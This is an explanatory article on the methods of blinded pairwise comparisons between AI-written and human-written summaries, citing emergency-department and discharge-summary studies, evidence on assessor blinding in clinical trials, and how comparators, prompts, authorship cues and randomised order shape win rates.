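# Blinded pairwise comparison of AI-written and human-written summaries by expert reviewers

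## What a blinded comparison of summaries can show

In a blinded pairwise comparison, a reviewer reads two summaries of the same material, one written by a person and one by an AI system, and decides which is better without knowing which is which. Researchers use this design when judging a summary's quality requires expertise, and when they suspect that reviewers' opinions about AI would otherwise bias their judgement. The reviewers are usually people who would rely on such summaries at work.

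### One study from start to finish

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, published in July 2026, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues ran such a comparison on what emergency doctors call one-liners. A one-liner is a single sentence near the top of a patient's note that gives the patient's age, sex, relevant medical history and reason for the visit. Doctors have to search a long record under time pressure to write one, and an omission can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

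The team began with 10,631 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 3,984 involved an adult with an earlier hospital admission, a discharge summary from that admission and an emergency note with a recognisable one-liner. The team sampled 300 visits, and reviewers completed 111. The team then dropped 12 in which the doctor's one-liner gave a different main complaint from the one the AI system had received, leaving 99.

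The *source document* is the material that both summaries condense. Here it was a packet of notes from the patient's most recent admission, with up to seven types of note and an average of about 5,600 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first selected the notes relevant to the complaint and then wrote its one-sentence summary, using a prompt that included three doctors' one-liners from similar cases as examples. Without the examples, it had confused past events with the current visit.

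The *comparator* is the human-written summary that the AI summary is judged against. Golchini and colleagues used the sentence that the treating doctor typed during the visit. People often call the human text in such a study the *gold standard*, meaning a benchmark of quality, but that quality has to be shown, and emergency doctors face 12 or 13 interruptions an hour. The doctors had also talked to the patient, which the model had not. A detail learned at the bedside and missing from the packet would look unsupported to a reviewer who had only the packet, so Golchini and colleagues call their results likely upper bounds on the model's advantage.

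A *pair* is one AI-written and one human-written summary of the same source document. A web page showed the two summaries side by side in random order, and reviewers referred to them by letter in their comments ("She's not actually on oxygen which is why I don't like A"). Since A is sometimes the doctor's summary and sometimes the model's, an *allocation key* records which letter stood for which author in each pair. *Blinding* means withholding this key from reviewers, and where possible from analysts, and *unblinding* means opening it once the scores are in.

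Twenty-one emergency physicians reviewed the summaries, 12 of them senior doctors and nine still in training. Each reviewed between one and ten cases, and no case had more than one reviewer, so the study could not measure *inter-rater agreement*, how often reviewers give the same answer. The reviewers first had a short session on the platform and the scales. In a full *calibration round*, reviewers also score the same practice items and compare their answers before the review starts.

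Reviewers rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on three qualities, then picked a favourite or declared a tie. These were the average ratings, adjusted for the fact that some reviewers mark harder than others:

| Quality rated | AI-written | Physician-written | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.07) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.74) |
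| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.35 to 0.99) |

Reviewers preferred the AI-written sentence in 50 pairs and the physician's in 38, and judged the two equal in 11. The model's *win rate*, the share of pairs in which reviewers preferred its summary, is therefore 50.5%, or 56.8% excluding ties.

Reviewers' written comments on 55 of the pairs give some idea of why they chose as they did. They often praised the model's sentences for being faithful to the chart and getting dates right. They favoured the doctors' sentences when these included the history that mattered for the current complaint, such as an old drug-resistant infection in a patient with abdominal pain. In some pairs, each sentence had something useful that the other lacked.

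Blinded comparisons commonly include a *guess question*, which asks reviewers which summary they think the AI system wrote. Golchini and colleagues don't report one in the main text of their article. Nobody told the 21 physicians who wrote each summary, but readers can't tell from the main text how many of them worked it out.

### Two routes from author to verdict

Who wrote a summary can affect a reviewer's verdict in two ways. The first is through differences in the text, such as when the model includes a diagnosis that the doctor left out, or invents one. The second is through the reviewer's belief about who wrote it. A reviewer who thinks a machine wrote a summary may read the same sentence with more suspicion, or more admiration, than if they thought a colleague had written it.

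A study that asks which summary is better needs the first route open and the second one shut. (A hospital that wants to know whether its staff will accept summaries openly marked as AI-written has a different question, and for that one it should leave the labels on.)

Even without a label, reviewers can sometimes infer who wrote a summary from *authorship cues* in the text, such as its format, length, phrasing or typing errors. In pilot tests, Golchini and colleagues found that the model was inconsistent in using doctors' abbreviations, such as "SOB" for shortness of breath and "HTN" for hypertension. They noticed that this made the sentences longer and might also signal a machine author, so they added a guide to medical abbreviations to the prompt.

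That example also shows why the two routes are hard to separate. Reviewers can fairly mark a one-liner down because a spelled-out term takes a busy reader longer to read, but not because the term hints at who wrote it. The team's prompt change affected both at once. Their result holds for GPT-4o with the abbreviation guide, and the published figures don't show how much of any benefit came from brevity and how much from hiding who wrote the summary.

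An invented example illustrates the effect of partial blinding. Suppose reviewers compare 100 pairs of summaries and, judging by the text alone, would choose the AI-written summary in 50 pairs and the human-written one in the other 50. Suppose also that they have a mild prejudice against AI writing, so that when they believe a machine wrote the summary they would otherwise have chosen, they switch to the other summary one time in five.

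With labels showing, the AI system loses 10 of its 50 wins and finishes with 40. If the labels are hidden, reviewers might identify the AI-written text correctly in 60 pairs, mistake the human-written text for it in 20, and have no opinion in the other 20. In the 60 pairs they identify correctly, the AI system should have won 30 but loses six of those. In the 20 pairs they get wrong, the prejudice hurts the human author, who should have won 10 but loses two. The AI system therefore loses six wins and gains two, finishing with 46.

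Hiding the label has therefore shrunk the error from ten points to four, but the study would still report a narrow human win where none exists. A prejudice of the same strength in favour of AI would give 54. The remaining error depends on the surplus of right guesses over wrong ones, here 40 in 100, which researchers can estimate by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each summary. The *blinding index* expresses how far the guesses depart from chance as a single number. To measure the prejudice itself, researchers need experiments that attach false labels to texts.

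### Why medicine blinds its assessors

Clinical trials faced the same problem long before AI-written summaries existed. Someone in a trial has to judge whether a wound has healed or a depression has lifted, and a person who hopes the new treatment works may see healing where a neutral colleague would not. Trial researchers call this observer bias, or detection bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) says that blinding has been an established principle of trial design since around 1950, although the paper's own results do not fit that principle well.

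In the medical experiment that most resembles a comparison of summaries, experts judged documents. Jadad, Moore and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*, gave 36 reports from pain research to 14 raters. Seven raters, chosen at random, received copies without the authors' names and affiliations, the journal, the date, the funding sources and the acknowledgements. The other seven received complete copies. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blinded raters gave an average score of 2.3 and the unblinded raters gave 2.7.

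The blinded raters also agreed with each other more than the open group did. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.76, against 0.56 for the open group. Each group had only seven people, but the chance assignment of raters should have favored the open group, because it included three of the four experienced trial researchers, who gave the most consistent scores of any kind of rater.

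Both findings make sense if a famous name or journal raises scores, and does so more for some raters than for others. Still, the result has not held up as a general rule. In *Blinded versus unblinded assessments of risk of bias*, Morissette, Tricco and colleagues (2021) reviewed the studies comparing blinded with unblinded appraisal of trial reports and found conflicting results. They concluded that blinding may not be necessary for appraising trial reports, given the time it takes to conceal a report properly.

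There is more evidence from patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Twenty-one of these trials, with 4,391 patients, had usable data. For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio for treatment failure by the blinded assessors' odds ratio, so a result below 1 means the unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment. The pooled result was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would typically have found about 0.51, a much larger benefit.

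Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their results. So few changes mattered because they tended to favor the treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded 421 failures among treated patients, while blinded assessors recorded 649. In the control groups the gap was smaller, with 563 failures against 686.

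A close pairwise comparison is fragile in the same way. If six of the 99 choices in the emergency-department study had been reversed, the result would have been a 44 to 44 tie instead of 50 to 38.

The contrary evidence comes from Moustgaard and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, who compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials of the same treatments across 142 meta-analyses. For assessors of subjective outcomes, where bias would be most expected, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) across 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials. This is almost no average difference, and the interval excludes anything near the 36% exaggeration found in 2012. The ratio also did not fall as outcomes became more subjective.

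Both findings can be right, because trials that blind their assessors differ from trials that don't in many other ways, and those differences can hide an effect as well as mimic one. Moustgaard and colleagues also point out that assessors can lose their blinding during a trial that still counts as blinded, which pulls the comparison towards no difference. Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of these problems, but few trials use two sets of assessors, one blinded and one not, and those few may be unusual. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled 47 studies of the question. The within-trial comparisons gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rated as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits.

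Within-trial results seem the better guide for planning a comparison of summaries, because the thing being judged stays the same and only what the assessor knows varies. But the size of the effects in those trials does not carry over to summaries. Trial assessors mostly hope the new treatment works, so the direction of their bias is predictable. Reviewers of AI-written text may lean either way, and a researcher who doesn't know the direction of a bias cannot correct for it afterwards. Moustgaard and colleagues, who had not expected their result, still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

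A second difference is that reviewers of summaries always see the author's own words, which makes blinding harder than in a trial. Trial assessors are only occasionally unblinded by what they see. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which this had plainly happened, for example because X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment.

The EQUATOR Network's *20a. Who was blinded* says that reports of medical trials should not just use the word "blinded" but state which people, such as data analysts, did not know the allocation. Golchini and colleagues make clear that their reviewers were blinded, but their article describes no blinding of the two authors who sorted the reviewers' comments into themes.

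### Early comparisons in AI research

AI researchers were asking people to choose between machine and human summaries well before hospitals became interested in GPT-4o, largely because they needed the choices to train models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI worked with Reddit posts. They hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a post, trained one model to predict those picks, and then adjusted the summarising model to score well on the predictions. Their baseline was the summary the poster had written.

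A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with feedback, beat the human summary 61% of the time. A model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so 43% of the time. A larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length, which lowered its win rate by about five points.

Those numbers impressed people at the time, but the human summaries that the models beat were a line or two that Reddit users had added to their own posts. On a second collection, of news articles, the hired judges preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human reference summary, which suggests the reference summaries were weak. The judges were also trained to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, and agreed with them 77% of the time. Training judges this way is useful for building a model, but it makes their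 preferences weaker evidence of what an independent expert would choose.

Two years later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported a 51% win rate over human summaries for a model trained on only 100 pieces of written feedback. GPT-3 without this training had a win rate of 19%, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's feedback-trained version of GPT-3, had 35%. The 51% had a margin of five points either way, about one standard error for 100 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low forties to about 60%.

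In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), Xiao Pu, Mingqi Gao and Xiaojun Wan reported that their evaluators preferred summaries by large language models to human-written ones, and argued that most conventional research on summarization was no longer needed. The models they tested are long out of date, and their claim was broader than any set of pairs could support, because a win rate applies only to particular texts, comparators and judges. Three years later, in a comparison with a newer model and emergency physicians as judges, the human-written sentence still won 38 of 99 pairs.

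## Choosing the human-written and AI-written summaries

When an AI system wins a blinded comparison, it has beaten the particular set of human summaries the researchers chose, so the meaning of the win depends on that choice. Researchers can collect summaries that people wrote as part of their ordinary work, pay people to write new ones, or reuse the reference summaries from a published dataset.

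| Comparator | What a win for the AI system supports | Where the bias usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | Its summaries are better than the ones readers get today | Towards the AI system, because the human authors were busy and were not writing for reviewers |
| Summaries written for the study | Its summaries are better than those of a capable person with the same task and a set amount of time | Towards the human authors, who take more time and care than on a normal day |
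| Archived references | Its summaries are better than the ones in that dataset | Either way, depending on who wrote the references and why |

### Routine summaries and the London discharge trial

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written discharge summaries at a group of London hospitals. The study used 1,294 real hospital stays, according to the research team's own account, Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted summaries from the patients' records for half of these stays, and the team kept the clinicians' original summaries for the other half.

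Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged AI-written and clinician-written ones without knowing which were which (Yesil, 2026, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*). They approved 92% of the AI-written summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. In the section on the patient's stay, 45.1% of the clinicians' texts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 26.2% of the AI's.

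Each hospital stay in the trial contributed only one summary, either human-written or AI-written, so doctors made no pairwise comparisons and the trial has no win rate. With about 650 stays in each group, differences between the two groups of patients should roughly even out, provided that stays were assigned to human or AI authors at random.

Clinicians had written the human summaries for real patients, but other doctors would not have signed three in ten of them without substantial changes. The way hospitals produce these documents partly explains this. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* that one clinician at the same hospitals often has to summarize a whole team's work under time pressure, from notes scattered across a record that is about 80% free text. Joshua Tung, of Singapore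 General Hospital, and colleagues write that discharge letters are a low priority compared with direct care and often fall to junior doctors. A single summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

The London result supports the claim that doctors find the model's drafts more acceptable than the summaries these hospitals were sending out, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the tool. The result does not show that GPT-4o mini writes better than a doctor with an hour to spare, although readers could easily take "outperform doctors", in Yesil's headline, to mean that.

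Routine summaries are weaker in some places than in others. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 true pairs at a Dutch academic hospital. The blinded clinicians gave the physicians' summaries a median of 5 out of 5 for completeness and the AI-written ones 4.5. The AI-written summaries scored higher on conciseness, and the total scores were level. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI-written one in 85.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with London's 70%, because trusting a summary is different from signing it, but the Dutch physicians' summaries were plainly a stronger comparator.

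Researchers who collect recent summaries from routine care have to check that people wrote them. Tools that draft clinical notes by listening to the consultation are now common in outpatient clinics, so a summary assumed to be human-written may contain a good deal of AI-generated text. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) largely avoided this problem by using hospital stays from 2019 to 2022.

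### Summaries written for the study

To compare an AI system with a person working under decent conditions, a researcher has to commission new summaries. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, clinicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, some with AI help and some without. Documents written by the AI system alone scored lowest in most areas of quality, but were about level with the unaided clinicians' documents on potential harm. Clinicians with AI help did best, averaging 7.8 out of 10 for discharge summaries. The unaided clinicians ranked above the AI system, which is roughly the reverse of London's result. The human-written summaries used for comparison may be part of the reason, but the cases and the scales also differed.

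An AI system's win against commissioned writers is better evidence of skill than a win against rushed ones. A loss to commissioned writers is harder to interpret, because they might have had two hours for a document that normally takes 20 minutes. The AI system could lose to them and still improve on the summaries family doctors receive now.

Commissioned writers also know that someone will judge their work, which tends to make them more careful than usual. Payment by the piece can make them less careful because it rewards speed. A writer working at home can also paste the source document into a chatbot. Researchers can forbid this, but they mostly can't check whether the writer complied.

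### Archived references and the "gold standard"

For years AI researchers tested summarising systems on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are the bullet points that the news sites printed with each article, and those in XSum are the opening sentences of BBC stories. Neither was written as a careful summary for a reader who would not see the article.

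In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found these references poor enough to make the models hard to assess. They hired freelance writers at $4 an article and asked them to write as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news. Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries on the scales already used for the old references, and the new ones scored much higher. With only the human text changed, a model that had looked better than people was now roughly level with them.

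When people call a reference a gold standard, they tend to skip the kind of rating those 100 summaries received, because the name implies that somebody has already done it. Without that rating, a reader who learns that an AI system "beat the gold standard" cannot tell whether the system was strong or the reference was weak. Another approach is to treat the human text as one more draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) reported that physicians' summaries needed more editing than AI-written ones to approach a quality standard, although the AI-written ones contained more invented details.

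Archived references can also be good. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, took theirs from five datasets, and these beat summaries from five recent models in most comparisons. But the published references might have been in the models' training data, so the team also ran a check with new ones. For this, 81 crowd workers wrote 120 summaries, 24 for each dataset, from the same instructions as the models. The workers had up to two hours per summary and could consult books and Wikipedia, but not AI tools.

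The lead of the human-written summaries grew on all five datasets, by 0.04 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale for informativeness and by 0.03 to 0.08 for faithfulness to the source. With 24 documents per dataset, changes this small could be partly chance, though all ten were increases.

Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning the models' earlier exposure to the references, had been hiding part of the human lead. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that had memorised the old reference would write the same summary, and benefit equally, whichever human text it was compared with. A simpler explanation seems to be that the new human summaries were slightly better than the old ones, perhaps because their writers were following the same instructions as the models. The check does make it much less likely that the human lead depended on some peculiarity of the archived texts.

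### When the author knew more than the reviewers

In the emergency-department study by Golchini and colleagues, the reviewers in effect checked both summaries against the notes the model had used. If a patient told her doctor at the bedside that she had stopped taking her blood thinner the week before, and the doctor correctly included this in the summary, a reviewer could mark it as a fabrication because the notes did not mention it.

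The model's lead was largest on accuracy, which fits this explanation. That result would fit equally well if busy doctors simply get more dates and diagnoses wrong, and readers can't tell the two explanations apart from the published figures.

Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring the penalty. They used automated tools to split summaries into single claims and check each claim twice, once against the source document alone and once against the source and the web. One of their datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with news reports for general readers. When the tools used only the source, the human texts scored 0.689 out of 1 and the models scored from 0.724 to 0.752. When the tools could also search the web, the human score recovered, because the human writers had added true background that was not in the paper. On the other four datasets, the human texts scored about 0.06 higher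 than the models' even when the tools used only the source, so the problem is worst where a good summary has to explain things.

Golchini and colleagues tried to limit this problem by dropping the 12 pairs with mismatched complaints. The model's version of the complaint came from the triage nurse's entry, so this removed pairs in which the doctor plainly disagreed with the nurse. It did not remove pairs in which they agreed on the complaint but the doctor had learned something else at the bedside.

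A drawback of the rule is that the study's result leaves out patients whose main problem is not the one in the triage entry. A doctor who works this out has done something valuable that a model working from the entry cannot do. The doctor's view of the main problem differed from the entry in about one review in nine in this sample, and a hospital that used the model would have to deal with such patients.

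Without the 12 dropped pairs, reviewers preferred the model's sentence to the doctor's by 50 to 38. If they had preferred the model's in all 12, the result would have been 62 to 38, and if they had preferred the doctor's in all 12, it would have been a tie at 50. When reviewers have already scored the dropped pairs, as they had here, a team can report the result both with and without them. It should also set the exclusion rule before scoring starts and have someone who has not seen the scores apply it.

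For future studies, Golchini and colleagues suggest either giving reviewers everything the treating doctor had or restricting the comparison to what is in the notes. The first is rarely possible afterwards because nobody recorded the bedside conversation. The second can mean deleting details from the doctor's sentence, which leaves a version no doctor wrote. It is cleaner to have a doctor who never met the patient write a new summary from the packet, but then the AI is no longer being compared with routine work. Simulated patients also give everyone the same information, but their records are tidier than real ones.

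### Sampling the source documents

A win rate also depends on which documents are summarized. Only 37% of the emergency visits qualified for Golchini and colleagues' study, and as they acknowledge, their entry rules favour complicated patients with long records. They kept every visit with a rare complaint but only a sample of those with common ones, which broadens the range of complaints but overrepresents the rare ones. The final set had eight patients with shortness of breath and four with chest pain, too few to show whether the model does better on one than the other.

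The length of the source documents can greatly affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues sorted the SciNews papers into thirds by length and had AI judges score the summaries. Human-written summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 points for the longest. A study that uses short documents to save reviewers' time may make the AI system look better than it would on longer ones. Half the patients in the London trial stayed three days or less, and Williams and colleagues limited their random sample of 100 to stays of three to six days. Neither result is much evidence of how the summaries would compare for a patient who spent two months in intensive care.

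Adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of documents. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* covers summaries of a single consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, so its finding is about that statement, no matter how many people rate the summaries.

### Choosing the AI-written summaries

Researchers usually adjust the prompt, the written instruction to the model, until the output looks right. If they then test the model on the same documents, the result will overstate its performance, because they have fitted the prompt to those documents. They can avoid this by setting some documents aside for testing at the start. Carenzo and colleagues developed their GPT-4 prompt on 43 cases and held back nine.

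The apparent progress in their figures can also mislead. Doctors refused to sign 47% of the summaries in the first round and 18% in the second, but between rounds the team had added a third answer, "yes, with minor changes". The share of plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%. On the nine held-back cases, doctors refused one summary, which is compatible with a true refusal rate from 2% to 43%.

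The prompt can shift a comparison by several points. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of instructing their models on 120 documents. These are the average win rates of the human summaries on each quality, so lower numbers are better for the models:

| Instruction to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a summary | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
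| Detailed instructions for the type of document | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Detailed, listing the main claims first | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Detailed, then correcting a first draft | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Faithfulness scores differed by ten points between the simplest instruction and the most elaborate. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's wording varies from run to run, changed informativeness and faithfulness scores by only about a point.

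Generating several AI-written summaries and submitting the best one can greatly raise the AI system's win rate. Suppose an AI system and a human author are equally good, so that any of their summaries of a document is as likely as any other to be the best. A single AI-written summary then wins half the time. If the researchers generate four and submit the best, the AI system wins 80% of the time, because the human summary wins only when it is the best of all five. Submitting the best of several is fair if the product itself selects the summary, or if the human author can also write four and choose one. If a researcher selects it by hand, the comparison is between a human author and an AI system with human help. Liu and colleagues generated one summary per document, which is the easiest rule to defend.

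Whether the human writers and the model need the same instructions depends on what the study is meant to show. To find out which writes better, researchers should give both the same instructions, including any criteria the reviewers will use. Otherwise one may win partly because it knew what the reviewers were looking for. To find out whether an AI tool would improve on current practice, researchers can use summaries that people wrote in their normal work, such as those by busy doctors without instructions, since the tool would replace these. Equal time makes little sense for a model that finishes in seconds, but a published study should still state how long the human writers had.

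It should also give the exact model version and the dates of use, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Liu and colleagues list both, and their models were unusually new, at most a few months old when the paper appeared in June 2026. Golchini and colleagues received ethics clearance in May 2025, when GPT-4o was already a year old. They posted a preprint, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, that August, and the journal version followed in July 2026. With a delay like that, a loss for the AI system goes out of date sooner than a win, because a hospital choosing a tool today would probably be choosing a better model.

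## Hiding authorship and assigning the pairs

Once the researchers have both sets of summaries, they have to remove the marks that show who wrote each one, then decide which reviewer sees which pair and in what order. Most of this work is clerical, but deciding how much of the wording to change is hard.

### Names, file data and layout

The first step is to remove anything that identifies the author, such as signatures, job titles and staff codes. AI output also needs to be checked for identifying details. When OpenAI tested several companies' models on professional tasks, outputs from xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's own name.

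It is easy to forget that a file can reveal who wrote a summary. A Word document can store its author's name and editing history, and a file name like "gpt_final_v3" identifies the source before anyone opens the file. Pasting both summaries as plain text into the same web page removes most of these clues.

Two studies also standardized layout to help hide authorship. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared the published lay summaries of 18 reviews of medical evidence with ChatGPT's summaries of the same reviews. They gave all 36 texts the same formatting in Word and left the content unchanged, including the model's mistakes. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, compared the published abstracts of 15 urology studies with abstracts by three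 AI models. They relabelled the human abstracts' headings to match the four in the AI prompt, since journals use different headings, and changed nothing else.

A reviewer can still look up a published text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. They left the original passages out of the comparison because judges might have read them or could find them with a search. Hospital notes are not on the web, but a reviewer from the same department may remember the patient.

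### Length limits

Even when summaries are formatted identically, their length can hint at who wrote them. Hack and colleagues told the models to write 230 to 250 words, but 35 of the 45 AI-written abstracts were longer than that. The AI-written abstracts ranged from 241 to 377 words, while the human ones, written to various journals' rules, ranged from 135 to 572. Average length did not differ significantly between the sources, but the three shortest abstracts and the longest were all human, so an extreme length was a good clue to human authorship.

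The cleanest way to match length is to give both writers the same limit before they start. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked both GPT-4 and family doctors to write a paragraph of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. This works only when the researchers commission the human summaries. If the summaries come from routine work, researchers can ask the model to match the length of each one and rerun it when it goes over, using a fixed rule such as taking the first output within the limit rather than the best.

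A study that matches summaries by length can't detect useful brevity, such as when a model adequately covers in 100 words what doctors cover in 300. A team that wants to know which summary is better to work with should probably leave length free, record it, and accept that it may hint at who wrote each summary.

### How far to edit the style

Even when the summaries share the same layout, their wording can reveal who wrote them. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories*, which compared AI-written summaries with those of resident physicians, acknowledges that its comparison "was not truly blinded" because expressions typical of ChatGPT may have alerted the raters.

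One way to hide authorship is to rewrite every text in the same style. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared research proposals by AI with proposals by human researchers. All the proposals followed one template, and an AI model then converted them into the same style. In a small test, expert judges distinguished the AI proposals from the human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Si read every human proposal to check that the model had preserved its content.

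That was a sensible choice for research ideas, where the prose is mostly a distraction. In a summary, the prose is part of what reviewers are judging. A rewriter that untangles a doctor's sentence removes a fault the reviewers should have marked down, and makes the human text read more like an AI's. It may also introduce errors, for example by changing "possible clot" to "clot".

Rewriting also leaves many clues to authorship in the text. *ECHO* (2026) tested a program that tries to link anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers, using both the style and the content of the review. Heavy AI rewriting reduced the information in the style from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information in the content only fell from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The program's ten best guesses included the right match 63.4% of the time before rewriting and 49.7% after it, compared with 5.3% by chance.

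Human reviewers don't work like that program, but summaries contain content cues too. In the urology study, GPT-5.5's abstracts averaged 66 numerical values each, and the human-written ones averaged 30. Deleting half the numbers to hide the author would change how informative the abstract is.

Having people edit the AI text by hand does not reliably hide its authorship either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts towards their own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing.

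*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on paid professional work, removed only the model names from filenames and left the style alone. It covers work products in general, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, across 44 occupations. The team wanted to keep each output as the model had produced it, and acknowledged that graders may have been able to tell where some came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude's outputs often used the first person.

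Golchini and colleagues added the guide to medical abbreviations to their model's prompt and left the doctors' sentences unchanged. A hospital that adopted the tool could use the same prompt, so the reviewers judged summaries that the tool could produce in practice. If researchers edit the summaries afterwards, reviewers judge wording that exists only in the study.

GDPval reports a similar case, although the team was trying to improve the work, not hide its author. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The squares were a defect, but a grader who had seen a few of them could also have used them to recognise the model. A new prompt, which among other things told the model to inspect its pages and avoid unusual characters, eliminated the squares and raised the model's win rate by five points. As with the abbreviation guide, it is not known how much of the gain came from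 hiding the author.

Editing can't remove every clue to authorship without also changing the quality under review, because the same feature can reveal who wrote a summary and affect how good it is. The most defensible policy seems to be to make the layout uniform after the summaries are written, change the AI's style only through a prompt that would also be used in practice, and leave the wording of the human summaries alone. Some reviewers will still recognise some authors, and the team has to measure how often this happens.

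### Random order and the allocation key

Someone now has to decide which summary in each pair becomes A. If the AI-written summary is always A, reviewers may work out the pattern, and any habit of favouring the first text read will help the AI every time. The order should therefore be random for each pair, and when two people review the same pair, one of them should see it reversed. A small allocation key might look like this:

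| Pair | Reviewer | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | AI | Human |
| 17 | 2 | Human | AI |
| 18 | 1 | Human | AI |
| 18 | 2 | AI | Human |

Each reviewer here sees the AI-written summary first once and second once, and each pair appears in both orders. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters compared two models' rewrites of 40 abstracts. The software randomized the order, with each model labeled A for exactly 20 abstracts.

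Tossing a coin for every pair is simpler and nearly as good in a large study. In 100 pairs, it will usually put the AI-written summary first 40 to 60 times. But a reviewer with only six pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of seeing the same type of summary first in all of them.

The key should stay with someone who neither scores nor analyses. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues let only the first author know which identifier belonged to which text, which protected the scoring. The analysis needs protection too, because analysts make choices such as which reviews to exclude and how to count ties, and someone who can see which choice helps the AI may lean towards it without noticing. In the study of rewritten abstracts, the first author prepared the rating tool and later merged the raters' notes. It would be better for different people to do these two jobs.

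The analyst needs to know which summaries share an author to calculate a win rate. The key-holder can supply a file that replaces the real names with "author X" and "author Y", and reveal who X and Y are only after the analysis is finished.

### Position effects

A position effect is a change in a summary's chance of winning that comes only from where it appears. Suppose reviewers judge 200 pairs without ties, with the AI-written summary first in 100 of them and second in the other 100. It wins 66% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The balanced estimate is the average of the two, 58%. Coming first adds 8 points to that and coming second takes 8 away, so the position effect is 8 points. (Some authors report the whole gap, which is 16.)

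The study would have reported a 66% win rate for the AI-written summaries if they had always come first, and 50% if they had always come second. An accidental imbalance would distort the result much less. If the AI-written summary came first in 60% of the pairs, the win rate would be 59.6%.

A team can check for a position effect without opening the key, by counting how often reviewers choose A. In this example A wins 66 times when it is the AI's summary and 50 times when it is the human's. That makes 116 wins out of 200, or 58%, which is 8 points above an even split. (It equals the AI's win rate only because of the numbers I chose for the example.)

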